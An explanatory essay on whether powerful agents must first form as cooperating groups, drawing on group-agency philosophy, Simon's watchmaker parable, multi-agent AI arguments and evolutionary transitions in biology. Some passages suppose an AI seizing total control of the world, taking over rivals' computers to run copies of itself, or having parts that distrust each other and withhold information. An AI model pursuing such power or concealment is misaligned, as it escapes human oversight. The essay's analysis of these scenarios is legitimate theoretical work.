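# Whether a very powerful agent must first be a group of cooperating agents

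## What the question asks

An agent is something that acts on the world in pursuit of goals. A person is an agent. On many accounts, so is a state or a large firm, even though it consists of people with goals of their own. The thirteen American states show one way such a larger agent can form. In the 1780s each state governed itself. The states had fought Britain together and shared a Congress, but that Congress could not tax anyone and had to ask the states for money. After the federal Constitution took effect in 1789, a national government could tax citizens directly and raise its own army. For some years between independence and union, the states worked together while each could still refuse to pay its share, and they often did.

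The question is whether every very powerful agent must first be a group of cooperating agents. Some writers expect that any such agent, including a future machine far more capable than people, will begin as smaller agents that cooperate and later merge. Others expect that a single agent could grow, copy itself or absorb its rivals without going through this phase. Much of the disagreement depends on what "agent", "group" and "must" mean.

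### Agents and their constituents

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defines an agent broadly enough to cover people, animals, machines and organisations. An agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs) and states that encode how it would like things to be (its goals), and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. List, a philosopher and political theorist, grants that even a thermostat can meet this definition, since it registers the actual temperature, holds a target temperature and switches the heating on or off to close the gap.

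A *unitary agent* is a system whose actions are best explained by one set of goals and beliefs, whatever the system is made of. This definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit applies the idea to collectives by asking whether it helps to model them as agents. It often helps with a corporation but rarely with a crowd in a shopping mall. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a larger agent real. On this definition a unitary agent can contain other agents, and Kulveit is most interested in cases where both the whole and its parts are worth modelling as agents.

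A commenter on Kulveit's post made the idea exact for a toy case. In this model, a decision counts as intentional only if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best one available. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both toss. Each player alone can have a reason to toss. A player who wants to match the other, and expects the other to counter any fixed choice, does best by tossing. The pair cannot have such a reason, because two tosses give each of the four possible results a one-quarter chance. Whatever the pair's preferences, the value of tossing is therefore the average of the values of those results. That average cannot exceed the value of the best result, which the pair could have chosen outright, so the players count as two agents rather than one. If both had chosen heads, a preference for two heads would explain their joint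 decision, and they could count as one agent. The commenter calls the model extremely simplistic, but it shows that two agents acting with intent do not necessarily form a single agent.

A *constituent* is a part of a larger agent that had, or still has, interests of its own. A *cooperative phase* is a period in which constituents work together for mutual benefit while each could still leave or defect. For example, the American states were in a cooperative phase before 1789.

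### What makes a group one agent

Cooperation alone does not turn a group into a unitary agent. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs share a plan, but List sees no need to say that a third agent carries it. But List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that some groups, such as companies, churches and states, are agents over and above their members. It is hard to explain how a group comes to have coherent beliefs of its own.

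*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) illustrates the difficulty with a court case taken from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the action? | Did the defendant do it? | Verdict |
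|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Liable |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Not liable |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Not liable |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Not liable |

Each judge reasons without error, but a majority accepts each premise while a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is therefore liable if the judges vote on the premises and apply the law to the results, but not if they vote only on the conclusion.

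The trouble is not peculiar to courts. Majority voting can fail in this way whenever the agenda contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together although any smaller selection of them can. Nor does it help much to look for a cleverer voting rule. In 2002 List and Pettit considered agendas with at least two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "p and q", and asked four things of a rule:

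- it accepts any combination of consistent and complete individual judgments;
- it always returns a consistent and complete group judgment;
- it settles every proposition by the same criterion, looking only at the members' judgments on that proposition;
- it gives every member equal weight.

They proved that no rule does all four. A group that wants coherent beliefs must therefore give up something else. A court that votes on premises gives up equal treatment of propositions, because it ignores what the judges think about liability. A group that lets one member decide everything gives up equal weight among members, but its beliefs are coherent because that member's judgments are already consistent.

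So a group needs a procedure that keeps its judgments consistent even when they differ from its members' judgments, and it needs members who act on the result. The group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In a second version of the case, also from List, the defendant is liable only if three premises are all true, and each judge rejects a different one. All three judges therefore think the defendant is not liable. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a court that votes on the premises finds the defendant liable.

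Sceptics reply that the members of a group act strategically. Judge 2 in the table can see that a vote on the premises will lead to liability, and can prevent this by voting insincerely that the contract did not forbid the action, so that this premise fails. Anyone who treated the court as a single mind would miss the reason for the verdict. The objection seems right about courts whose members behave like this, though it hardly shows that all do. It suggests that a procedure is not enough without *conflict suppression*, meaning any arrangement that stops constituents from gaining at the expense of the whole.

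A group agent cannot adopt its own first procedure, because the group is not an agent until it has one, so someone else has to establish it. If the future members do so by agreement, they cooperate before they are one agent, but they may not if a conqueror or founder imposes the procedure.

### Five routes to a larger agent

Single powerful agents could come about in at least five ways.

- *Merger by agreement*: independent agents become one because each expects to gain.
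- *Absorption*: one agent takes over others by force, purchase or capture.
- *Staying together*: one agent divides or copies itself, and the copies remain a group.
- *Growth of one agent*: a single agent gains power by enlarging or improving itself, with no constituents added.
- *Outside design*: a builder who is not a constituent assembles the parts into one system.

Merger by agreement best fits the idea that a very powerful agent must first be a group of cooperating agents. Growth of a single agent doesn't fit, because that agent has nobody to cooperate with. The other three routes need to be examined case by case. For instance, copies that stay together may cooperate from the start, but it is an open question whether they ever had separate interests. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, which tries to map how advanced AI systems might acquire and keep power, simply assumes that agents with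 the same goals coordinate well enough to count as one.

Real cases can also fit two routes at once. Hoffman describes a negotiated surrender in which a weaker agent holds 30% of the pair's joint resources. The stronger agent takes everything, but first changes its own goals so that it will spend some share, between nothing and 30%, on what the weaker one wanted. This is absorption, because the weaker agent yields to avoid a fight it would lose, but it is also a bargain that leaves both better off than fighting would. If every surrender counted as cooperation, most conquests would count as cooperative phases, so the definition depends on whether each party could still have left.

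### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that a powerful agent must first be a cooperating group can be strict, practical or historical.

On the strict reading, an agent can become very powerful only by first being a group of cooperating agents. A single agent that became very powerful without a cooperative phase would refute this claim, however slow or lucky its rise. A sound demonstration that such an agent could arise would also refute it, even if none exists yet.

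On the practical reading, routes without a cooperative phase are possible, but none is likely enough or fast enough to matter. A counterexample therefore can't be a freak case. It has to be a route of this kind with a fair chance of succeeding before cooperating rivals do. Speed matters because, as Hoffman explains, an agent that already controlled everything would have both the motive and the means to stop any competitor from arising, so only the fastest feasible path to total control is relevant.

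On the historical reading, every very powerful agent so far was first a group of cooperating agents. One well-documented exception would refute this claim, but it has to be a real case rather than an imagined machine. "Powerful" has to mean powerful by the standards of the time, because no agent has yet controlled the whole world.

If the strict claim is true, the other two follow, but the reverse does not hold. The step from history to the future most needs support. Past agents were made of living bodies, which may explain much of the pattern. Hoffman notes that much of what a person can produce depends on that person, so a conqueror who kills a rival gains the land but loses the rival's skill. A digital agent that seized a rival's computers could run copies of itself on them. If this difference explains why conquest was a poor choice in the past, even a historical pattern without exceptions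 would be weaker evidence about machines than it seems.

### How the claim can become trivial

The claim is trivially true if every part of an agent counts as an agent. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of working notes, attributes to Falandays and colleagues (2022) and to the biologist Michael Levin the view that all intelligence is collective, meaning that every intelligent system consists of suitably coordinated subsystems that are themselves intelligent in the right way. On this view, every agent is a group, whether powerful or weak, so a lone agent that grew powerful without ever meeting another would confirm the claim as well as a federation would.

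The notes suggest a milder, graded reading of Levin. Each system gets a score for how much of an agent it is, and a system with score *x* consists of subsystems that score only slightly less, *x* − *ε*, with no sharp line between agents and everything else. This may well be a good description of bodies and brains, but it leaves open whether the parts ever had a choice. List denies that the visual cortex or the muscles are agents of a person's actions, and neither could have declined to be part of the person.

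The notes also report a suggestion from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who models agents as coalitions of smaller ones, that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness. This means it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. An American state passes this test, but a thermostat doesn't. The requirement may be too strict for biology, where cells can have conflicting interests without any grasp of their situation. Here, the parts need only have had interests of their own and been able to leave or defect. These conditions are enough to make the claim worth arguing about, because under them it could be false.

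The other way to make the claim trivial is to count the cooperation of the people who build the agent. Almost any complicated machine takes many cooperating people to make, so no machine could then be a counterexample. But building something does not by itself make someone a part of it. Two parents cooperate to have a child, and neither becomes a part of the child. List draws a related distinction for organisations between those who design a group agent, such as its founders, and those who act on its behalf. The same person can do both, like the politicians who wrote the American Constitution and then held office under it.

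The answer depends on whether the cooperating parties become part of the new agent. Engineers who build a machine and then leave were never part of it, so theirs is a case of design from outside. If they stay and run it jointly, they and the machine may together form a larger agent. The engineers would then be part of that larger agent, but still not part of the machine.

### The singleton and the long-term future

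The extreme case of a powerful agent is a *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

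Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many different independent agents with separate aims, as a liberal democracy does. He allows that it could even consist only of a moral code that everybody follows because its followers favour one another. A singleton of that kind would arise through cooperation, but one that began with a decisive technological lead might not. Bostrom considers such a lead a plausible origin too.

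He considers it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. A singleton could end arms races and other contests that separate powers cannot stop. But a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it or take in its refugees, and it might last forever.

The route matters to people who care about that future because it affects whose goals the final agent has. If a cooperative phase is unavoidable, several parties will have some bargaining power while the terms are still open, and work on institutions and agreements could shape the result. If one agent can skip the phase, the result depends far more on what that agent wants. Hoffman draws a similar contrast for AI, in which getting the values right might be the only problem that matters if a single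 system ends up in control, while a world of many agents also needs institutions that keep cooperation worthwhile. Even a cooperative beginning protects only those who take part in it, and a coalition can treat its members fairly and everyone else badly.

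## General arguments that a group must come first

Some arguments for a cooperative phase do not depend on the details of cells, states or computers. One is that complicated things form far more easily from smaller things that already work. Another is that many independent agents can learn more than one agent can. If either argument held for every kind of agent, it would apply to future machines too.

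### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems arise much faster when the stages on the way to them are stable. He illustrated this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 pieces each. Customers often interrupt them by telephone. Tempus builds each watch in one long assembly, which falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer. Hora joins ten pieces into a subassembly, ten subassemblies into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten parts, and an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

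Suppose that the phone has a 1% chance of ringing at each placement. Let E(n) be the expected number of placements it takes to finish an assembly of n pieces, including the wasted ones. The watchmaker must first get to n − 1 pieces and then try to add the last. If the phone rings at that moment, he starts again from nothing and needs another E(n) placements. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n),

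and since an assembly of no pieces takes no work, this works out to

E(n) = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

Tempus, with n = 1,000, needs about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora needs 10.57 for each assembly of ten, or about 1,170 for the 111 assemblies in a watch. Hora is therefore nearly 2,000 times as fast.

Simon got his ratio of about 4,000 by multiplying three others. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies as Tempus, but Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (100 placements against 5) and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. The product (1/111 × 20 × 20,000) is roughly 3,600, which Simon rounded up.

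Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, corrects the calculation and traces the mistake to the factor of 20, where Simon compared the work lost per interruption instead of per completed assembly. Simon's product in effect counts five placements for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten placements. Hora's real workload is almost twice what Simon allowed, so Hora's advantage is still enormous but about half as large as Simon calculated.

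Simon then applied the parable to evolution, where parts come together by chance rather than being assembled by a watchmaker. Stable combinations last and become parts of larger ones. If every level combines ten parts, a system of a thousand pieces needs three levels and a system of a million needs six. The larger system should then take only about twice as long to form, provided that the subassemblies at each level form at the same time. Simon didn't take such figures literally, but he concluded that complex systems are so often hierarchies because other forms have not had time to evolve. For powerful agents, this would support the practical reading of the claim, that other routes exist but are too slow to matter.

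### From stable parts to cooperating agents

Simon's argument supports stable intermediate stages, but it needs a further premise to show that those stages are groups of agents. The subassemblies in Hora's watches hold together because of how they fit. Their pieces have no interests, and no subassembly could have refused to join.

A third watchmaker, whose unfinished watch never falls apart, makes the gap clear. When a call interrupts him, he loses only the piece he is holding, so he needs on average 1,000 / 0.99, or about 1,010, placements per watch. The same formulas give the expected placements per watch at other rates of interruption.

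| Chance of interruption at each placement | One long assembly that falls apart | 111 subassemblies of ten | One long assembly that holds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,010 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1,001 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,000 |

The third watchmaker beats Hora in every row without making any subassemblies. Hora's advantage over Tempus also depends heavily on how often they are interrupted. At a rate of one in a thousand, it shrinks to a factor of about 1.5, and with no interruptions Hora is slower because he must make 110 extra joins.

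Simon knew of such cases. He treated nylon, a chain of identical units that is stable at any length, as the limiting case of a hierarchy. For agents, however, that limiting case looks like a single agent growing by adding one thing at a time and keeping what it adds. A computer program that regularly saves its work also has stable intermediate stages.

Another of Simon's examples also involves only one agent. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. Simon compares each solved dial to a stable subassembly.

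The missing premise is more plausible where there is no builder. A half-finished system needs something to keep it from falling apart, and a living thing largely does this for itself by feeding, repairing itself and reproducing. A stable stage of that kind does have interests. Designed systems can do without such stages. Saltzer notes that MS-DOS, an early operating system for personal computers, and the World Wide Web both began with little or no hierarchy and acquired some only later. He suggests that designers created such systems directly, before selection of the kind Simon describes had time to act on them.

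Parts that have their own interests need not have cooperated to form the whole. Simon's political example is the empire of Alexander the Great, who combined the Macedonian state he had inherited with Persia and others. Persia was a stable part with its own interests, but Alexander conquered it. Simon suggests, leaving it to historians to judge, that Alexander had more trouble on the Scythian and Indian frontiers, where there were no large stable states to take over. If he is right, stable parts make absorption easier, as well as merger by agreement.

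### Search and local knowledge

The argument from search gives a more direct reason to want several agents. Difficult problems have many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere, and nobody can tell in advance which they are. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) conclude that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). According to the theorem, a group of solvers with diverse methods can be expected to do better on sufficiently difficult problems than a group of the best individual solvers. Different methods get stuck in different places, so one solver can often continue where another stalls.

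Diversity can also keep a community from abandoning an unpopular idea. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether peptic ulcers came from excess stomach acid or from bacteria. Early studies favoured acid, and an influential one in 1954 seemed to rule bacteria out. Research on the bacterial explanation nearly stopped, but a few dissenters continued, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the evidence that vindicated it. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest that a more uniform community might have lost the idea. They add that careful work and bold speculation conflict with each other, so a community does better to divide them among its members than to expect both from one person.

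Local knowledge gives independent agents another advantage. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is held by people on the spot. For example, a shopkeeper knows better than head office what the neighbourhood will buy next week. Even if head office could collect such facts from every branch, it might still stock all of them for an average customer rather than for each branch's own customers.

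These seem to be real advantages of groups, though we would need experiments to learn how large they are for AI agents. It is less clear that the groups must consist of constituents in the sense used here. In the result that Singer and Garzino Demo cite, the solvers all face the same problem and use different methods, but they don't necessarily want different things. One company could build and run such a team, and no member would have had an alternative to leave for. Specialisation doesn't require independence either, since the cells of an animal's body specialise far more than free-living cells do.

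If a group's strength comes from diversity, the group has a reason not to merge into one agent. The search argument can support a cooperative phase followed by a merger only if diversity matters less later on, or if the merged agent can keep it. But if a merged agent can keep diversity inside itself, an agent that never merged might be able to create it too.

### Exploration inside a single agent

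Human experience suggests that this is hard. Large firms rarely produce new businesses as well as the surrounding economy does, and successful scientists often stay with whatever made them successful. But the causes may not apply to a machine. Managers resist new products that would reduce sales of old ones, and firms are reluctant to give inventors the large ownership stakes that would motivate them as founders. These are conflicts of interest between people, which an agent with one set of goals throughout would not have. A scientist also has only one career and a fairly fixed temperament, while a machine with enough computers could follow many lines of work at once and approach each one differently.

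Variety alone is easy to produce. Mutations are mostly random and independent of one another, so a single agent could imitate them by making random changes to its own designs. A single system can also produce competition. Google DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, by creating a league of different players within one system and setting them against each other, which helped to stop the program from settling on a narrow style.

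Local knowledge may also become less of an obstacle as communication improves. Large internet companies already centrally plan a range of activity that planners in the early twentieth century could not have managed. A single agent could search more efficiently than a market, where inventors duplicate one another's work and repeat failures they never heard about.

A single agent would find it harder to reproduce the deliberate, prolonged search of people who back an idea that almost everyone else thinks is bad. Such people can get much further from current practice than random variation would. To match them, the agent would have to let parts of itself work for long periods on ideas it thinks are bad, and then take in what they had learned. It would lose the discovery if it interfered too early, but the parts might become separate agents if it left them alone for too long.

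The most serious worry is that a single agent's errors are correlated. Suppose ten independent investors each have a 90% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea. The chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the ten are branches of one agent and share a single judgement, the chance is 10%, and adding more branches doesn't help. An agent that knew this could use several evaluators with different standards, and set aside resources for projects it expected to fail. It could also make some choices at random, which would eventually reach the neglected ideas but waste much effort. The optimal policy in principle is Bayes-optimal exploration, which values each trial partly for what the agent might learn from it. However, no realistic agent could compute this policy exactly, and it is optimal only relative to the hypotheses the agent starts with.

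Even so, a single agent with very advanced technology could probably reproduce most of what a group gains from exploration. People have often built systems that far outperform their natural equivalents, and none of these remedies needs an outside partner. This is a guess about distant technology, and the correlated errors could be hard to remove. An agent with enough independent evaluators inside it might also start to look like a group, but it would already have been an agent when it created that group.

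### Distance and divided information

The philosopher Nora Ammann reaches a similar conclusion from physical limits. In *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* (2021), she starts from the premise that any system at or above human level must keep learning after it is deployed, because the world keeps changing. Some of what it needs to learn is available only in particular places. Moving that information to a central processor takes time and energy, so the system will probably develop local units that process and compress it first. Since no signal is instantaneous, different parts of the system will have different information at any given moment. Ammann concludes that these differences will turn the parts into something like separate individuals.

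The earlier steps are fairly safe. A critic might object that a good enough system could simulate the rest of the world and stop collecting data, but a perfect simulation is implausible. Ammann gives a different reply, that the simulation would take exponential time because the problem is in the complexity class NP. That argument fails as stated, since NP includes many easy problems. Delays are also unavoidable, because light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, which is a long time for a fast computer.

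The argument depends on its last step, which is also its weakest. Two branches of a bank can follow the same policy even though they know different things about their customers. Poor communication also doesn't always lead to a greater number of separate purposes. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that collectives of more than about a thousand people cannot establish complicated shared values, and so fall back on the simple aim of preserving the collective.

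Ammann anticipates part of this objection. She accepts that it may be legitimate to call a tightly connected system a singleton, and she treats individuality as a matter of degree. When the same food, poison or news affects all the parts of a system, even selfish parts have reason to coordinate. She worries about what happens when those connections weaken. She imagines a system that sends part of itself to a distant region of the universe. The two parts learn and change while separated. When they reunite, each may suspect that the other has been plotting against it, and may withhold information that bears on its own security.

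Suspicion of that kind would make them two agents for most purposes. But the halves have reason to distrust each other only if, besides being far apart, their goals can change through learning and neither can check what the other now wants. If they could inspect each other reliably, or if their goals stayed fixed while their beliefs changed, they could share what they had learned and continue as one agent.

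Ammann doesn't claim that her argument is sufficient, and when she later posted it, she warned that it had holes. Even if every step were sound, it would show how one system becomes many. The system in her thought experiment starts as a single agent with no earlier partners, and then sends part of itself away.

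## How separate organisms become one organism

Biology has the best-studied cases of many agents becoming one. A human body consists of trillions of cells, whose distant ancestors were single cells that lived and reproduced alone. Biologists call this kind of change an *evolutionary transition in individuality*, in which individuals that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole.

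An organism's interests here are whatever leaves the most copies of its genes in later generations, through its own offspring or those of its relatives. The term doesn't imply that cells or genes want anything. Bourke (2023) explains in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that members of a group are in conflict when different outcomes would best serve their interests. Such a conflict may never show in their behavior. For example, in an ant colony whose queen has mated with several males, each worker would do best to raise full sisters rather than half-sisters as new queens, but the workers cannot tell them apart.

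### The steps of a transition

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a completed transition. First, things that could once reproduce independently can now reproduce only as part of a larger unit. Second, the unit has so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as having a single purpose, much like a unitary agent.

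The process starts when a group forms, either because cells fail to separate after dividing or because free-living cells gather. The group has to offer some advantage, such as protection from predators. The benefits must also go to the members that help, or to their relatives. Otherwise cheats, which take the benefits without helping, outbreed the helpers. So something must limit conflict, such as the way the group forms or a mechanism that evolves later.

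The members can then specialise. In some volvocine algae, large cells reproduce while small ones beat their whip-like flagella to keep the colony afloat. Specialisation helps when doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the output. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to spend on two tasks, and a cell's output on a task is the square of its effort. If both cells split their effort equally, each task yields ¼ + ¼ = ½. If each cell takes one task, each task yields 1. But if output is the square root of effort, splitting yields about 1.4 per task and specialising still yields 1, so the cells do better as generalists.

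Finally, the members lose the ability to reproduce alone. In the more complex termite societies, queens cannot rear their young without workers, and workers cannot reproduce. Some losses may bring no benefit. Bacteria that live inside a host often form small asexual populations, in which chance can delete mildly useful genes, and the host may then take over the missing function. West and colleagues note that almost nobody has studied why particular abilities disappear.

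The order can vary, since partners from different species are already specialised when they meet. Many groups also cooperate without becoming one organism. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but still have appreciable conflict. Human societies and cellular slime moulds meet neither condition, according to West and colleagues. Slime mould cells usually live alone and gather only in hard times.

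### Which changes count

The idea of major transitions comes from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) pointed out that there is no theoretical reason for living things to become more complex. They suggested that some lineages became more complex through a few large changes in how organisms store and transmit information. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the eight changes they originally proposed. Szathmáry (2015) revised the list in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*.

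| Change on the 1995 list | Szathmáry's revision | Does it create a new individual, by the criteria of West and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules come to share compartments, and separate genes join into chromosomes (two entries) | Merged into the origin of protocells, the forerunners of cells | Yes, as the origin of genomes |
| DNA and protein take over from RNA | Recast as the origin of the genetic code and of translation | No |
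| Cells with nuclei arise from simpler cells | Kept | Yes |
| Sexual populations arise from asexual ones | Dropped as a separate entry | No |
| Many-celled organisms arise from single cells | Kept | Yes |
| Solitary animals form colonies | Kept | Yes, in the most integrated colonies |
| Primate groups become human societies | Kept | No |

Szathmáry also added plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, whose ancestors were free-living bacteria. Critics mainly complained that the original list lacked unity. Language, for example, changed how people pass on information but did not make them parts of a higher-level organism. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes how attention has since shifted to cases where new individuals form from older ones. Those are the cases relevant to whether powerful agents begin as groups.

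### Hamilton's rule

A cell in the skin leaves no descendants outside the body, and neither do most worker ants outside the colony. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in the 1960s how natural selection could favour such sacrifice. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. For full siblings it is ½, so giving up one offspring pays only if a brother or sister then has more than two extra.

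In a clone, every member has the same genes, so *r* = 1 and the rule becomes *b* > *c*. Selection favors helping whenever the rest of the group gains more than the helper loses, which is also when the group as a whole gains. A cell in a clone therefore has the same interests as the group.

The same condition, *b* > *c*, applies to an insect that helps its parents breed, provided that the parents mate only with each other. The extra offspring are then its full siblings, which are as closely related to it as its own offspring would be, so the two relatednesses cancel. Consistent with this, West and colleagues report that *eusociality*, in which some members of a colony breed and others work, has evolved only where parents were monogamous for life or reproduced asexually.

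Bourke shows that such a family still has conflicts that a clone lacks. A larva that becomes a worker lets a sister become a queen in its place, and so gets nieces and nephews (relatedness ¼) instead of offspring (½). A worker that replaces its mother as queen loses nothing, because it gets offspring (½) instead of siblings (½). But the mother then gets grandchildren (¼) instead of offspring (½), and the other workers get nieces and nephews (¼) instead of siblings (½). In a clone, all these values are 1. The conflicts can waste potential workers, as in *Melipona* colonies, where between 5% and 14% of individuals compete to become queens.

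Relatedness alone is not enough either. Nowak et al. (2010), in *Evolution of eusociality*, object that very many species reproduce clonally or have closely related sisters, yet few have become eusocial. The objection works against the claim that kinship is sufficient, but Hamilton's rule also requires a large enough benefit, which many species may never have had.

### Selection at two levels

Selection within a group can oppose selection between groups. Suppose two groups have ten members each, and each member has one offspring plus five times the share of cooperators in its group. Each cooperator has one fewer offspring than this.

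| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring of each non-cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups, but their share of the whole population rises because Group A has more than twice as many offspring as Group B. The *Price equation*, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects. Let *z* be the share of cooperators in a group, *w* the average number of offspring per member of that group, and *w̄* the average over the whole population. For groups of equal size,

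w̄ × (change in the overall share) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

The first term is the covariance between a group's success, *w*, and its share of cooperators. It is positive if groups with more cooperators do better. The second is the average change within groups, Δz, with more weight on the groups that leave more offspring. Here *w* is 4.2 in Group A and 1.8 in Group B, and the average, *w̄*, is 3. The covariance is 0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing their sum, 0.20, by *w̄* gives a rise of 6.7 percentage points in the overall share of cooperators.

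If each group had kept its original mix, the cooperators' share would have risen by 12 points to 62%, but selection within groups reduced that gain by 5.3 points.

The size of the first term depends on how different the groups are. In this example, relatedness within a group (counting each member as part of its own group) equals the fraction of the total variation that lies between groups. Each cooperator gives its group five extra offspring in total, so *b* = 5, and *c* = 1. Sorting the same twenty individuals into different groups gives different results.

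| Cooperators in the two groups | *r* | *rb* − *c* | Overall share after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −1 | 42% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 4 | 83% |

In the last row, every group is uniform, as a clone would be. The within-group term is zero, and only differences between groups matter.

The advantage in the middle row lasts only if something renews it. If the two groups keep growing, the cooperators' overall share reaches about 64% in the third generation and then falls, because by then nearly everyone belongs to Group A, where the cooperators' share is still shrinking. A lasting transition therefore needs some way to maintain variation between groups while limiting it within them.

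### Relatives and unrelated partners

Relatives and unrelated partners face different problems in becoming one organism. In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, David Queller calls transitions that join similar units *fraternal* and those that join unlike units *egalitarian*. Cells formed animals, and insects formed colonies, through fraternal transitions. The complex cell formed through an egalitarian one, since its nucleus and mitochondria descend from different microbes.

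A fraternal group, one made up of relatives, gains at first from size and specialises later. Its members can give up reproduction completely because their relatives pass on the same genes. Queller (2000), in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, concludes that high relatedness made this possible in both animals and insect colonies. Such a group needs a way to reproduce as a group. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, identifies this as a problem of development, because something has to regulate a life cycle in which whole collectives produce new ones. A clump of cells that only grows and breaks apart has hardly begun to regulate such a cycle.

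Egalitarian partners have complementary abilities from the start, but neither can stop reproducing, because the other doesn't carry its genes. They must coordinate their reproduction and pass to the next generation together. The most direct way is for the host's offspring to inherit its partner. If bacteria pass only from parent to offspring, and those in each host are clones of one another, they can increase their numbers only by helping the host reproduce. Genetically different bacteria could still compete inside the host.

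Partners that meet afresh in each generation need other ways to maintain cooperation. Legumes give more resources to root bacteria that supply them with more nitrogen, and some squid expel luminous bacteria that fail to produce light. These sanctions can sustain cooperation among unrelated partners, but West and colleagues doubt that they suppress conflict enough for the partners to become one organism. The legume and its bacteria can also live without each other.

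The earliest genes had a similar problem. If several kinds of molecule help one another replicate, a parasite that takes this help without giving any can replicate faster than they do. Szathmáry describes a model in which the molecules are enclosed in compartments that grow and divide. Compartments with a good balance of useful genes outgrow those full of parasites, so selection between compartments counteracts selection inside them. Chromosomes reduce the conflict further, because genes on the same chromosome replicate together, so none can easily outpace the others.

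### How organisms suppress conflict

Most animals and plants begin life as a single cell. This *single-cell bottleneck* makes each new body a clone, which restores relatedness among its cells to 1 in every generation. It also exposes cheating cells to selection between bodies. A mutation that makes a cell exploit its neighbours may spread inside one body, but if it enters an egg, every cell of the offspring carries it and has only other exploiters as neighbours. In terms of the Price equation, the bottleneck turns variation within bodies into variation between them.

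There is strong evidence that it matters whether cells stay together after dividing. West and colleagues report that multicellular life has become obligatory only in lineages whose cells do so. In lineages whose cells gather from separate places, such as slime moulds, cells can still live alone, even when those that gather are close relatives.

A second device is a separate *germ line*, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. In many animals these separate from the other cells early in development. A mutant liver cell can still multiply, but it cannot pass its mutation to the next generation. Bourke reports a hypothesis about how this separation could have evolved without any cell enforcing it. As mutations accumulate, a body's cell lineages diverge genetically. A lineage that mutates less stays closer to the original, so the others are on average more closely related to it than to one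 another. Selection would then favour leaving reproduction to that lineage.

Social insects have a more active method. Ants, bees and wasps produce males from unfertilised eggs, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. Her relatedness to her own son is ½, to her brother (the queen's son) ¼, to a full sister's son ⅜ and to a half-sister's son ⅛. If the queen has mated with many males, most other workers are half-sisters, so each worker would gain by laying eggs herself but lose if the others did. When more than two males father equal shares of the workers, workers are on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons.

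Honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs, which biologists call *worker policing*. This is so effective that a worker gains almost nothing by laying, and natural selection has left few workers that try. Policing therefore changed what was in the workers' interests, as well as what they could do.

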